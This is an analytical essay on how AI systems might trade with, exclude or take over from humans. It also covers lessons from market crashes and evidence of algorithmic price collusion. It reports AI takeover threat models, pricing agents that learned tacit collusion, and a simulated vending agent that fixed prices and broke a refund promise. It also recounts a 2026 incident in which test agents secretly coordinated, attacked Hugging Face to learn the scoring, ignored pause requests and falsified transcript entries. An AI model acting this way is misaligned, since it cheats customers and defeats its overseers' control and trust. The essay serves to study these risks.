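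A treaty in which humans and AIs promised not to destroy each other would not work, since nobody would be left to enforce it after a breach. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as companies can. An AI might then trade a cancer cure for computing time. Courts can enforce bargains of that size, and each bargain leaves both sides better off and gives them a reason to keep trading.

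The AI would compare the value of future trade with what it could gain by attacking. Suppose trade with humans is worth 2 a year to it, and it values each year's trade at 90% of the previous year's. Peace is worth 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20. Suppose human resources are worth 25, an attack has a 60% chance of capturing them, and the expected loss from the conflict is 5. Attacking is worth 0.6 × 25 − 5 = 10.

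| Situation | Value of trading | Value of attacking | AI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 20 | 10 | Trade |
| The AI grows stronger: a 98% chance of success at a cost of 1 | 20 | 23.5 | Attack |
| Human work loses value: trade is worth 0.5 a year | 5 | 10 | Attack |
| Both sides know that trade will end after three years | 5.4 | 10 | Attack now |

Salib and Goldstein stress that an AI that could defeat humanity may still prefer to trade. But this holds only if trade stays valuable for a long time, or at least if neither side can be sure that it won't. They admit that their proposal will do little good once people have no comparative advantage left, meaning no work that an AI would benefit from leaving to them.

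Salib explains comparative advantage using the example of a tax lawyer in *44*, a 2025 episode of Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP. She bills $2,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. A preparer who charges $300 an hour needs a full hour, but hiring him still leaves her $700 better off, because she can bill a client $1,000 for the half hour she saves. For the same reason, an AI that is better than people at everything might still hire them to sweep its server rooms.

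However, as Bostrom warned, the wage might not be enough to live on. If an AI can do a person's daily work in one minute of computing that costs $6 an hour, the person can earn at most 10 cents a day. If the AI has such valuable uses for its chips that computing costs $60,000 an hour, the person could earn up to $1,000 a day. Filan adds that explaining a job to a person might take an AI more effort than doing it. Salib accepts that either problem could end the trade.

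Salib uses Guatemala as a historical example. The United States could seize its natural resources without meaningful military resistance, but he thinks it prefers to buy Guatemalan coffee because conquest would cost more than trade. This is a fair explanation of why Guatemala still exists, but a weaker party may survive and trade without being free to make its own decisions. In 1954, the CIA helped overthrow Guatemala's elected president after he took unused land from an American fruit company.

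Salib and Goldstein's model also has only two sides, humans and AIs. With several AIs, one that profits from trading with people might defend them against another. But it might instead accept a share of people's property from the other AI, much as Poland's neighbours divided the country among themselves despite trading with it.

Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs every human right. They think AIs could use rights to privacy, self-improvement and unlimited copying to become much stronger, which would make people less safe. The second row of the table supports this view. But separate rules for AIs would draw the clear line between AIs and humans that Grace warns against. Rules that make AIs easier to control may therefore make it easier for AIs to see humans as outsiders.

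### Could AIs leave humans out?

Kokotajlo uses the conquistadors to argue that an AI could take over without being stronger than the rest of the world combined. It could advise one group of people, help them defeat the others, and become the real ruler while that group did most of the fighting. He cites Francisco Pizarro, who attacked the Inca empire with 168 soldiers, and Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. He thinks they had better technology than their enemies, though not overwhelmingly so, and more experience of this kind of conquest.

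Readers objected that European diseases accounted for much of the conquistadors' success. Kokotajlo replied that smallpox also killed Cortés's allies, and that Albuquerque succeeded without a plague. He says he is not a historian. After reading more history, he reported in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* that his overall opinion had not changed.

Kokotajlo's claim that the conquistadors had few failures is weaker. The conquistador Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and only four survived. Florida had no emperor to capture and no empire whose subjects might rebel. His argument therefore requires human groups that hate or fear one another enough to accept a clever AI's help, and a centre of power that the AI can seize.

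The conquistadors also fought one another. Cortés had to defeat Narváez in the middle of his campaign, and Pizarro's followers fought a civil war in Peru. Kokotajlo concludes that AIs could conquer the world while competing fiercely among themselves. If he is right, rivalry between AIs won't reliably protect people, although Ethiopia shows that people might exploit it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI go further and argue that AIs could agree among themselves and leave humans out. To do so, AIs would have to trust one another without human courts and gain more from humans' resources than they would lose by taking them. If they built that trust by inspecting one another's code, it would exclude humans almost automatically, since nobody can inspect a person's intentions in the same way. Hanson's argument, by contrast, holds only if AIs rely on a law that also covers people and can't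 easily remove people from it.

Humans have the most to bargain with while AIs still need them to run power stations and make chips. Salib suggests that the first AIs to receive rights might have to accept rules that slow further AI progress. Such a deal could still break down once the AIs no longer needed anyone's permission. The Tlaxcalans had similar leverage when they negotiated with Cortés, who badly needed their army. Spain let them keep their own local government for generations but also made them subjects of its king.

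## What do market crashes show about fast automated systems?

Automated systems can together do great damage that none of their owners intends, and the best-documented cases come from financial markets. Trading programs have competed there for decades, some reacting within thousandths of a second, and regulators can trace individual trades afterwards. Several times, these programs have moved prices much further than any news could explain. Regulators call the wider danger systemic risk, the risk that one failure spreads until the whole system stops working.

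### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On May 6, 2010, American share prices were already falling because investors feared a Greek debt crisis. The crash began in the market for the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. According to *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), the official report by the CFTC and SEC, which regulate futures and shares, a mutual-fund company decided to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. The regulators did not name the company, but Mother Jones (2010) identified it as Waddell & Reed.

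The company used a program that aimed to sell contracts at 9% of the previous minute's total trading volume, whatever the price. It finished selling in about 20 minutes, though it had once taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts.

| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The program starts selling. High-frequency traders, long-term investors and others buy the first contracts |
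| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders sell about 2,000 of the contracts they have bought, and the price falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts, often with one another, but end up with only about 200 more |
| 2:45:28 | Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remain, under 1% of the morning's level. The exchange halts trading for five seconds |
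| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes. The price steadies and starts to rise |
| 2:51 | The program finishes selling |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is nearly back to its price before the crash |

High-frequency traders are firms whose programs buy and sell very quickly and rarely hold anything for long. When they traded contracts among themselves, each trade added to the volume that the fund's program used to set its pace of selling. For example, if 10,000 contracts trade in one minute, the program sells 900 in the next. If fast traders also pass another 10,000 back and forth in that minute, the program sells 1,800, although no new buyer has arrived. During the crash, volume per minute was nearly eight times what it had been earlier in the day.

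The fall in E-mini prices spread to individual shares as arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, bought the cheap E-minis and sold the shares in the index. Many firms had set their systems to pause when prices moved abnormally, so their orders disappeared. For some shares, the only remaining offers to buy were placeholders that no dealer expected anyone to accept, some at one cent. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

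Several market participants disputed the regulators' explanation, telling Euromoney's *Securities trading* that the fund's sale was not the cause. The 75,000 contracts were only about 1.5% of the 5.1 million traded that day. But much of this volume came from traders who quickly sold whatever they bought, so it is more useful to compare the sale with trades by investors who kept their positions. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that these investors sold about 80,000 contracts and bought about 50,000 between 2:32 and 2:45. The fund had sold 35,000 by 2:45, which is more than the difference of about 30,000.

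The crash may have had other causes. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel, including on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty the next year, but economists disagree about how much his orders contributed to the crash.

*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) uses confidential records that identify every account in the E-mini market. It classes 16 accounts as high-frequency traders and 179 slower ones as market makers. Both groups buy and sell all day without building up large holdings. The high-frequency traders together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the market makers never more than 1,500, so they could not fill a gap of 30,000 contracts.

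On 6 May, the fast traders behaved much as they had on the three previous days. They tended to buy as prices rose and sell as prices fell, and they often took the last contracts available at one price just before the price moved. In a calm market, this makes prices change slightly sooner, but that day their selling used up buy orders when very few were left.

In the 2014 version of their paper, Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders contributed to the crash but did not cause it. In the version that the *Journal of Finance* accepted in 2016, they claim only that these traders' pattern of trading did not change as prices fell. They avoid drawing conclusions about causes, because prices and holdings affect each other. Other researchers may never be able to check the result, because the data are secret. If it is right, though, programs that were working just as they did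 on quiet days helped to make a crash worse, and testing any of them alone would probably not have revealed the danger.

### Similar strategies and a single bug

In August 2007, many quantitative hedge funds, which choose shares by statistical rules, lost a lot of money in the same few days. The economists Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo investigated the losses in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* They could not see the funds' records, so they simulated a simple strategy of the same general kind, which bought shares that had just done badly and bet against those that had just done well. It lost 6.85% between Tuesday 7 August and Thursday 9 August, while the S&P 500 fell only about 1%. The strategy then gained 5.92% on Friday.

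Khandani and Lo think that at least one large fund had to raise cash quickly, perhaps because of losses on mortgages. Its sales pushed down the prices of shares that other funds also owned because they used similar rules. Those funds had bought with borrowed money, so they had to sell too. A fund with positions four times as large as those in the simulation would have lost about 27% in three days, and many such funds would have had to sell before the recovery on Friday. The evidence for this explanation is indirect, but the explanation fits both the sudden losses and the quick rebound.

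The funds traded alike because they had studied the same price data and much of the same research and reached similar conclusions. They had not agreed to do so, or even told one another what they owned. Each fund could have looked well diversified to its own risk managers, who could not see how many other funds held the same shares.

In 2012, an incomplete software update caused a different kind of disaster at Knight Capital, a large American trading firm. A technician preparing for the 1 August launch forgot to copy the new software to one of eight servers. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on an old function, so the eighth server ran the old code, which kept sending orders because it did not register that they had already been filled. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the other seven servers, which then began to fail in the same way.

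In about 45 minutes, the system turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight lost over $460 million, and other investors had to rescue it within days. The rest of the market recovered quickly, mainly because the error was confined to one firm. Firms can guard against a bug like this by testing their own software and limiting how much it can spend. The losses of 2007 were harder to prevent, because no fund's software was broken.

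### When do shocks spread?

In 1972 the ecologist Robert May worked out when a large system with random connections becomes unstable. Many ecologists then believed that complex ecosystems were more stable than simple ones. May imagined *n* species near an equilibrium, each of which would return to its usual numbers at a rate of 1 if the others had no effect on it. Each species affects any other with probability *C*. The effects are equally likely to be positive or negative, and their typical size (the standard deviation) is *σ*. If *n* is large, the system will almost certainly recover from a small disturbance when

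*σ*√(*nC*) < 1,

and almost certainly will not when the left side is greater than 1.

Suppose we replace the species with 100 trading programs. Each program reacts to one in ten of the others, and the typical strength of a reaction is 0.3. The left side is then 0.3 × √10 ≈ 0.95, so a disturbance dies away. If each program reacts to one in five of the others with the same typical strength, the left side is 0.3 × √20 ≈ 1.34, and the disturbance grows.

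The formula contains a square root because random influences partly cancel out, but when programs all sell in response to others selling, their influences add up. If each of the 100 programs reacts to ten others with a strength of 0.3, always in the same direction, the number to compare with 1 is 10 × 0.3 = 3. This feedback, in which a fall in prices causes sales that make prices fall further, makes a group of similar programs much less stable than a mixed group with as many connections.

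After the 2008 financial crisis, May and Andrew Haldane, an economist at the Bank of England, applied ideas from ecology to banks in *Systemic Risk in Banking Ecosystems* (2011). They argued that each bank had diversified to spread its own risks, but that all had done so in the same way and had come to own similar assets. They wanted banks, especially the largest and best-connected, to hold more capital to absorb losses, and they wanted regulators to consider how diverse the whole system was.

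The physicist Neil Johnson answered in the same issue of *Nature* that it is risky to propose policy by analogy. His caution is justified here, because banks don't lend to one another at random, and bankers may change their plans when they see trouble coming. Ecologists have also found that the arrangement of species can make a real food web stable when a random one of the same size would not be. May's condition is a good reason to doubt that more connections always make a system safer, but a regulator can't use it to work out how many connections are too many.

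Lending between banks can make small losses harmless and large ones much worse. Suppose 12 banks each have capital of 4 and have lent 20 to other banks. A bank fails if it loses more than its capital, and a failed bank repays nothing.

| Banks that fail at first | Total failures if the banks lend in pairs | Total failures if each bank lends equally to all the others |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | Up to 4 | 2 |
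| 3 | Up to 6 | 12 |

When every bank lends to all the others, the remaining banks can absorb the losses from one failure, but the combined losses from several can make them all fail. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Asuman Ozdaglar and Alireza Tahbaz-Salehi proved a more general version of this result in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (2015). A long run of harmless small failures is therefore weak evidence that a system would survive a large one.

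### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker automatically halts trading when prices move too far or too fast. One caused the five-second pause in 2010. During the pause, the exchange's computer stopped making trades but let traders enter, change and cancel orders. It then set a new price by auction. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, says the pause let buyers return and started the recovery. The company has an interest in saying so, but prices did turn within seconds, and Kirilenko and colleagues also recommend short pauses. Nobody can know whether prices would have recovered as quickly without the pause.

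American regulators later tightened the rules for the whole stock market. Trading now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, for another 15 if it falls 13%, and for the rest of the day if it falls 20%. The market reached the first limit four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. A working group of exchanges and other financial firms concluded that the halts had worked as intended, though it was partly judging its members' own system.

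China's circuit breaker lasted four trading days. From January 2016, a 5% fall in the CSI 300 index of large Chinese companies stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. Both limits were reached on 4 January, the rule's first trading day. On 7 January, the index fell 5% within 15 minutes of the opening, and when trading resumed, the fall reached 7% almost at once. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

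Traders who feared that a halt would stop them selling had a reason to sell before it began. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), Hui Chen and colleagues use a mathematical model to show how this can happen. Investors who have borrowed to buy shares can't reduce their holdings during a halt, so they sell as the limit gets closer, which makes the price more volatile and more likely to reach the limit. The small gap between China's two limits, two percentage points compared with six between the first two American ones, probably made the problem worse. But Chinese shares were also falling for other reasons, so the circuit breaker doesn't explain the whole fall.

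Halts can also cause trouble if they stop only part of a market. On 24 August 2015, American rules for individual securities triggered nearly 1,300 trading halts. Traders could not easily work out what an investment fund was worth while some of the shares it owned were not trading, and the prices of some funds fell far below the value of their holdings. If regulators tried to pause AI systems, they would face similar choices about where to set the limit and which systems to stop. An AI agent, a system that carries out a series of actions by itself, might even learn to act faster as it neared a limit.

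### Would AI traders follow one another?

Trading firms use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research, according to *Agents of change* (2026), a speech by Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England. She thinks this could change quickly. If many AI agents responded to the same event in the same way, they could make prices swing more violently in a crisis, especially if their goals had drifted from the ones their owners gave them.

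Early experiments give some reason to think AI traders would trade more steadily than people. In *LLM Trading* (2025), Thomas Henning and colleagues tested large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in a classroom market where human traders usually create a bubble. The models mostly kept prices close to what the asset was worth, and bubbles were small. But the models' strategies varied less than people's do.

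Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee, in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), repeated a well-known herding experiment with language models as the traders. Each trader gets a private hint about an asset's value, sees what earlier traders did, and decides whether to buy or sell. People sometimes ignore their hint and follow the crowd. The models relied more on their own hints, but they could be made to herd when they were told to maximise profit and following others was the profitable choice.

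These results concern traders who copy one another. The funds of 2007 got into trouble without copying anyone, because they already used similar rules, and AI traders could do the same. If thousands of them run on the same model and read the same news, they could all sell at once even if each ignores what the others do. In the simulated stock market of Alejandro Lopez-Lira's *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (2025), the models followed their instructions closely even when that lost them money, which suggests that traders with similar instructions could easily act together.

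In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), Hammond, Chan and colleagues expect many AI agents to run on a few similar models, because few companies can afford to build the best ones. Developers also train these models on much of the same data, so agents from different companies may share weaknesses.

Having several developers would help only a little. Suppose 1,000 traders each buy or sell one share with equal probability. If they decide independently, the typical gap between buyers and sellers is about 32 shares (√1,000). If they all use one model and always do the same thing, the gap is 1,000. If they are split equally among five unrelated models, it is still about 450 (200 × √5). A market served by five AI companies could therefore look competitive and be almost as easy to unbalance as one served by a monopoly. This example leaves out differences in traders' holdings and instructions,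 both of which would make the gap smaller.

The Bank of England is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, on simulations of how an agent's design affects herding. Breeden says this work could also test remedies. Developers might build public goals, such as stable markets, into an agent's objectives, or regulators might create a kill switch that limits or stops trading across the market when faulty AI causes a meltdown. The kill switch would be easier to check, because an exchange can stop all trading without first finding out which model is at fault. It is harder to confirm that an agent will still pursue a public goal when its owner is losing money.

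### AI agents outside markets

Many of the tasks companies may give AI agents, such as writing software, ordering supplies or running parts of a power grid, do not happen on an exchange. The five-second pause in 2010 stopped all E-mini trading because every trade went through one computer. AI agents can communicate through many companies' systems at once. A developer can switch off the agents that run on its own servers, but it cannot switch off other people's copies of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

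Problems could also spread very fast among AI agents. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which a single doctored image made one AI agent break its safety rules and pass the image on. In a simulated network of up to a million agents, the number of steps needed to infect every agent grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. If the number of infected agents doubled at each step, one infected agent would become a million in about 20 steps (2²⁰ ≈ 1.05 million). Real agents would use different software and might have better defences, but someone would still have to notice the problem within the first few steps.

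A sudden fall in a market price alerts regulators, attracts outside buyers and can trigger a circuit breaker. Errors among AI agents may produce no such signal. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, and tested after each rewrite whether it could still answer factual questions about the original. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. Today's models would probably do much better, but a reader who saw only the eighth version would still have no way to tell how much had changed.

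Hammond and colleagues suggest monitoring whole networks of agents, for example by tracking how often AIs deal with one another instead of with people and which agents have become central. Regulators could watch these measures, but deciding what level should trigger a halt is much harder than it is with a price.

Exchanges can also cancel trades. The investors who sold shares for a cent in 2010 got them back because the loss existed only in the exchanges' records. But traders did not know at the time which trades would stand, and CME Group later called for uniform rules set in advance. Two years later, the exchange cancelled Knight's trades in only six stocks, and the rest stood. Cancelling a record cannot undo the harm when an AI agent leaks a secret or damages a machine.

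In a panic, a central bank can also protect banks by acting as lender of last resort, lending to sound banks when nobody else will. It can do this on a huge scale because it creates the money. No institution can create working computers in the same way. When a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024, technicians had to repair many of them by hand.

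Breeden asks whether important financial firms should have completely separate backup systems, or arrangements that let one institution take over another's basic services. Ukraine's banks started a programme of this kind in 2022, during Russia's attacks on the power supply. An AI agent's backup would need to run on a different model and different computers, or the same fault could disable both. Companies would have to pay for the backup in ordinary times, when it earns nothing.

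## Does competition among AI systems protect the people they serve?

Market crashes are rare, and markets usually serve customers fairly well even though no seller is responsible for customers' welfare. Adam Smith explained in 1776 that a baker serves his customers because he wants their money. If his bread gets worse, they can go to another baker. Some people hope that competition will make AI systems serve humans well in the same way, without anyone needing to be sure that any one system is benevolent.

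Suppose a firm has 1,000 customers and earns 10 from each. By lowering quality, it could earn 12 from each customer who stays. It loses money by doing so only if more than one in six leave. For the threat of leaving to protect people, four conditions need to hold:

- Buyers can tell when they are getting a bad deal.
- There are several sellers, and they act independently.
- Courts can make sellers keep their promises.
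- The harm from a bad product falls on the people who make or buy it.

Independence matters because customers who leave one firm need a better one to go to. The economist Albert Hirschman pointed out in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that if every firm has the same fault, unhappy customers may only trade one firm for another. If two firms like the one in the example both lower quality, and each loses 300 customers to the other, each still has 1,000 customers and earns 12,000 instead of 10,000.

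### How pricing algorithms learn not to compete

Rivals can also keep prices high without an agreement, because each learns that the others will punish undercutting. Economists call this tacit collusion. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether simple learning programs would develop it on their own.

In their main experiment, two firms sell similar products that cost 1 to make, and both set a price at the same time in each period. With 100 potential customers, their formula for demand gives these profits:

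| Price that both firms charge | Profit for each firm per period |
|---|---|
| 1.47, the competitive price | 22 |
| 1.78, the most common price that both programs settled on | 32 |
| 1.92, the price a monopolist would set for both products | 34 |

If both firms charge 1.78, one can earn about 36 for a single period by undercutting the other, a gain of 4. But if the other responds and both charge the competitive price for just one period, each loses 10. Undercutting is therefore profitable only if the rival does not react.

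The programs use a method called Q-learning. Each can choose from 15 prices and remembers what both firms charged in the last period, which gives 225 possible situations. It keeps a table of 225 × 15 = 3,375 estimates, one for each price in each situation. An estimate is the total profit that the program expects from then on, with each period's profit worth 95% of the previous one's. After each choice, the program updates one estimate:

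new estimate = (1 − *α*) × old estimate + *α* × (profit now + 0.95 × best estimate in the new situation).

Here *α* is the weight given to new evidence, 0.15 in the experiment that Calvano and colleagues studied most closely. Keeping the price at 1.78 forever is worth 32/(1 − 0.95) = 640. Suppose a program's estimate for undercutting is 650, so it undercuts and earns 36. Its rival then lowers its price, and the program's best estimate in this new situation is 610. The new evidence is worth 36 + 0.95 × 610 ≈ 616, so the estimate for undercutting falls to 0.85 × 650 + 0.15 × 616 ≈ 645. Two more results like this take it below 640, and keeping the price at 1.78 then has the higher estimate.

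Both programs start by setting prices at random, then experiment less and less. Neither has instructions to punish the other. The rival probably learns to react to a price cut because a firm that keeps its price high after being undercut loses customers.

Calvano and colleagues measured the result as a "profit gain", which is 0% at competitive profits and 100% at monopoly profits. The average gain was between 70% and 90% across the settings they tried. High prices could also mean that the programs had failed to learn, so the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single period. In the next period, its rival cut its price by about 13% from 1.78, and prices usually returned to their old level after five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. Programs with no memory, which could not punish a price cut, charged nearly competitive prices. This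 is strong evidence that the threat of punishment, or at least something that works like it, kept prices high.

Adding competitors reduced the profit gain, but only from 85% with two firms to 64% with three and 56% with four. In early experiments with human sellers, tacit collusion was rare with three sellers and almost unknown with four or more, although some later experiments found more of it. Competition among four AI sellers may therefore protect customers less than competition among four human sellers.

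The experiment's main weakness is that the programs learned slowly. At typical settings they needed about 850,000 periods, or 590 days if they set one price a minute. A firm could train its program in a simulation first, but the simulation would have to resemble the real market.

### Petrol stations in Germany

In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied a real market, German petrol stations. Since 2013, these stations have had to report every price change to the authorities in real time. Drivers can use this information to find cheap petrol, and stations can use it to track rivals' prices with pricing software, which became widely available in 2017.

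No public record shows which stations bought the software, so the researchers looked for sudden changes in how stations behaved. They used four measures, including how often a station changed its prices and how fast it reacted to competitors, and looked for stations where at least two of them changed suddenly within four weeks. Clark and Ershov (2023), in a summary with the same title, report that about 20% of stations met this test, mostly around the summer of 2017.

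Well-managed stations might both buy the software and earn more, which would make the software look more profitable than it was. The researchers therefore predicted whether a station would adopt the software from the share of its brand's stations that had. They used this share because head offices often help stations install new technology for reasons that have little to do with conditions at any one station. The researchers estimated that the software raised stations' margins, the gap between retail and wholesale prices, by about 15%.

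Stations with no local competitors gained nothing from the software, so better forecasts of demand probably don't explain the higher margins elsewhere, since they should have helped these stations too. In places with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software, and then by almost 40% compared with places where none did. In an earlier draft, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) found that the increase began about a year after adoption, which suggests that the software needed time to learn. Stations in these markets also became more likely to match a competitor's price cut at once, but no more likely to match an increase.

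The study can't show what the software was doing, and the researchers had to infer which stations used it. Some neighbouring stations may have bought the same product, in which case one program was setting prices for competing stations. But the results fit tacit collusion better than the other explanations the researchers considered.

### Language models collude faster

Large language models can set prices without a long training period in each market. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two GPT-4 agents in almost the same market that Calvano and colleagues had used. In each of 300 periods, each agent saw prices and its own sales from up to 100 past periods, read the notes it had written earlier, and set a price. The researchers instructed it to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning collusion or revealing that the competitor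 was also an AI.

The researchers compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. In one, they repeated that the agent should avoid anything that undermined profit. In the other, they reminded it that a price below the competitor's usually sells more. Both versions led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to much higher prices and profits close to a monopolist's. A manager could easily write either instruction without meaning to fix prices.

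Agents sometimes wrote that they wanted to avoid a price war. To test whether this concern affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned to an early point in a run, replaced the agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and ran it again. They did this about 3,000 times, and the agents then set substantially higher prices. This shows that the concern can raise prices, but the test doesn't measure how much of the original increase it explains. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned a price war.

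More capable models may not compete harder. Fish and colleagues report that their results also hold for GPT-5.2, a much later model. They cite a study of human managers in which those with stronger cognitive skills preferred to keep prices high, while those with weaker skills undercut competitors and earned less.

Language-model agents can also collude by avoiding competition with one another. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents chose how much of several products to sell and, without being told to, divided the market between them. Customers in such a market have little real choice, even though it has several sellers.

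In early 2026, Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in business, reported on a simulation in which models ran competing vending machines. Claude Opus 4.6 messaged its three rivals and persuaded them to fix prices, sent competitors to expensive suppliers, and promised a customer a refund that it never paid. Andon Labs had told the models to do whatever it took to make money, and some of Claude's reasoning suggested that it knew the business was simulated, so this is weak evidence about what a company's agent would do under ordinary instructions. The simulation does show that an agent can compete fiercely with its rivals while cheating its customers.

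### Are copies of one model separate rivals?

In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of several models by giving tens of thousands of AI agents separate tasks to do alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how the agents departed from this plan. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

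About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and they looked for ways to cheat. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to learn how the test was scored. Around 95% of the agents involved were copies of one research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

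OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that agents divided up the work and took on one another's goals. Each agent had its own task, but some risked failing it to gather information for the group. OpenAI believes this behaviour grew out of training models to work in teams.

The agents were not competitors, because one agent's success did not reduce another's chances. The incident therefore does not show that copies of a model would collude when they represent rival businesses. OpenAI also describes agents that sometimes cooperated poorly, getting in one another's way and ignoring requests to pause. But giving the copies separate tasks and trying to keep them apart was not enough to make them independent.

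The investigation had a similar problem. Wijk and colleagues had far too much material to read in six days, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, even though copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They saw no sign that the model lied to them, but they could not rule that out.

In ordinary markets, competing firms may already share a pricing program. Clark and Ershov mention more than 20 lawsuits from 2022 and 2023 against RealPage, whose software recommends rents. Tenants claimed that landlords had used it to coordinate higher rents. Buyers and sellers could soon use the same model. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) cites a guide from Anthropic to building both shopping agents and merchant agents with Claude. This would do no harm if each agent bargained only for its own side, but a shopper could not easily check whether it did.

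### When the seller knows more than the buyer

In economics, principal-agent theory deals with cases where one person, the principal, relies on another, the agent, who knows more and wants something different. Patients depend on doctors in this way, and shareholders on managers. The usual remedies are to watch what the agent does or to pay for good results. Both are difficult if the principal cannot recognise good work even afterwards. For example, a driver can tell that his car runs after a repair, but not whether it needed the new part.

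Competition doesn't solve this problem. *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed* (2008), by the economists Steven Levitt and Chad Syverson, compared houses that American estate agents sold for clients with houses they sold for themselves. The agents' own houses sold for about 3.7% more and stayed on the market about ten days longer. An agent who personally keeps 1.5% of the price gets only $150 for earning a client another $10,000, so the agent gains by advising the client to accept an early offer. Clients had plenty of agents to choose from, but few could tell that they had received poor advice.

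AI advisers might have the same fault for a different reason. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it flattered users too much. The company said it had focused too much on users' short-term feedback. Users had rewarded answers they liked, which did not always help them. In the earlier example, a firm may keep all its customers if they enjoy a worse product.

People could let their own AI agents compare options for them. Microsoft researchers tried this in *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market in which some agents shopped for customers and others represented businesses. The shopping agents did well when search worked perfectly, but every model tended to accept the first offer it received. Replying quickly therefore gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as offering better quality, and businesses that learned this would compete on speed.

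Firms can watch AI agents more closely than human ones, because they can record everything an agent does and run the same test thousands of times. But an agent may interfere with the record. In July, many of OpenAI's agents looked for ways to do this, and Wijk and colleagues found small false entries in about 7% of the transcripts they examined.

Contracts offer more protection, at least when there is a company to sue. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discount, rejecting the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Fish and colleagues quote an American antitrust official who said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." But firms that collude tacitly break no promise to a customer, and in most countries they act legally if they never communicate. A court also can't do much about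 an agent that nobody admits to running.

### Successful firms and harmed outsiders

Even honest sellers with well-informed customers can harm other people. Suppose each of 100 firms can earn an extra $2 by using a process that causes $5 of damage, spread evenly among them. A firm that uses it gains $2 and bears only $0.05 of the damage it causes. If all of them use it, each gains $2 and loses $5. Oil companies competed for drivers for decades while selling leaded petrol, which poisoned people whether or not they drove. Governments ended this by banning leaded petrol, and the last country to sell it for cars stopped in 2021.

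Andrew Critch thinks something similar could happen to humanity as a whole. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), he imagines companies that gradually let AI take over their management. The automated companies work faster and trade mostly with one another, so slower companies have to automate too. Each company meets its targets, and for a while people get richer. Eventually nobody can understand what the companies are doing or shut them down, and their production uses up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

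Critch argues that competition itself would produce the disaster in his story, without any single AI having to plan a takeover. He also argues that fixing one company would not help because others would take its place. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, objected that an AI that really served its owners would warn them that they were about to die and help them prevent it. He therefore thinks the story still depends on AI systems that fail the people they work for.

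Christiano's objection is strong if owners can act on the warning. But in the example with 100 firms, an honest adviser would tell each owner that everyone was heading for a loss and that stopping alone would cost the firm nearly 2. Good advice would help the owners see that they needed a common rule, but they would still have to agree on one and enforce it. Critch's scenario is most plausible if the companies can move faster than governments or have become rich enough to influence them.

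### Narrow services and designed markets

Eric Drexler is more hopeful. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argues that people could get the benefits of very advanced AI from many specialised services, such as one that designs a bridge and another that checks the design. Each would do a limited job with limited resources and then stop. People would choose among competing proposals, and no service would need long-term aims of its own. On this view, several of the dangers above come from building AI as long-lived agents in charge of whole businesses.

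Much of today's AI works on short, limited tasks, but developers sell general models that can do many jobs, and customers increasingly want agents that can complete a project without supervision. A company that puts a person between every two services may also lose business to one that doesn't. The July incident suggests another difficulty, because agents combined their separate, limited tasks into a larger project that nobody had assigned.

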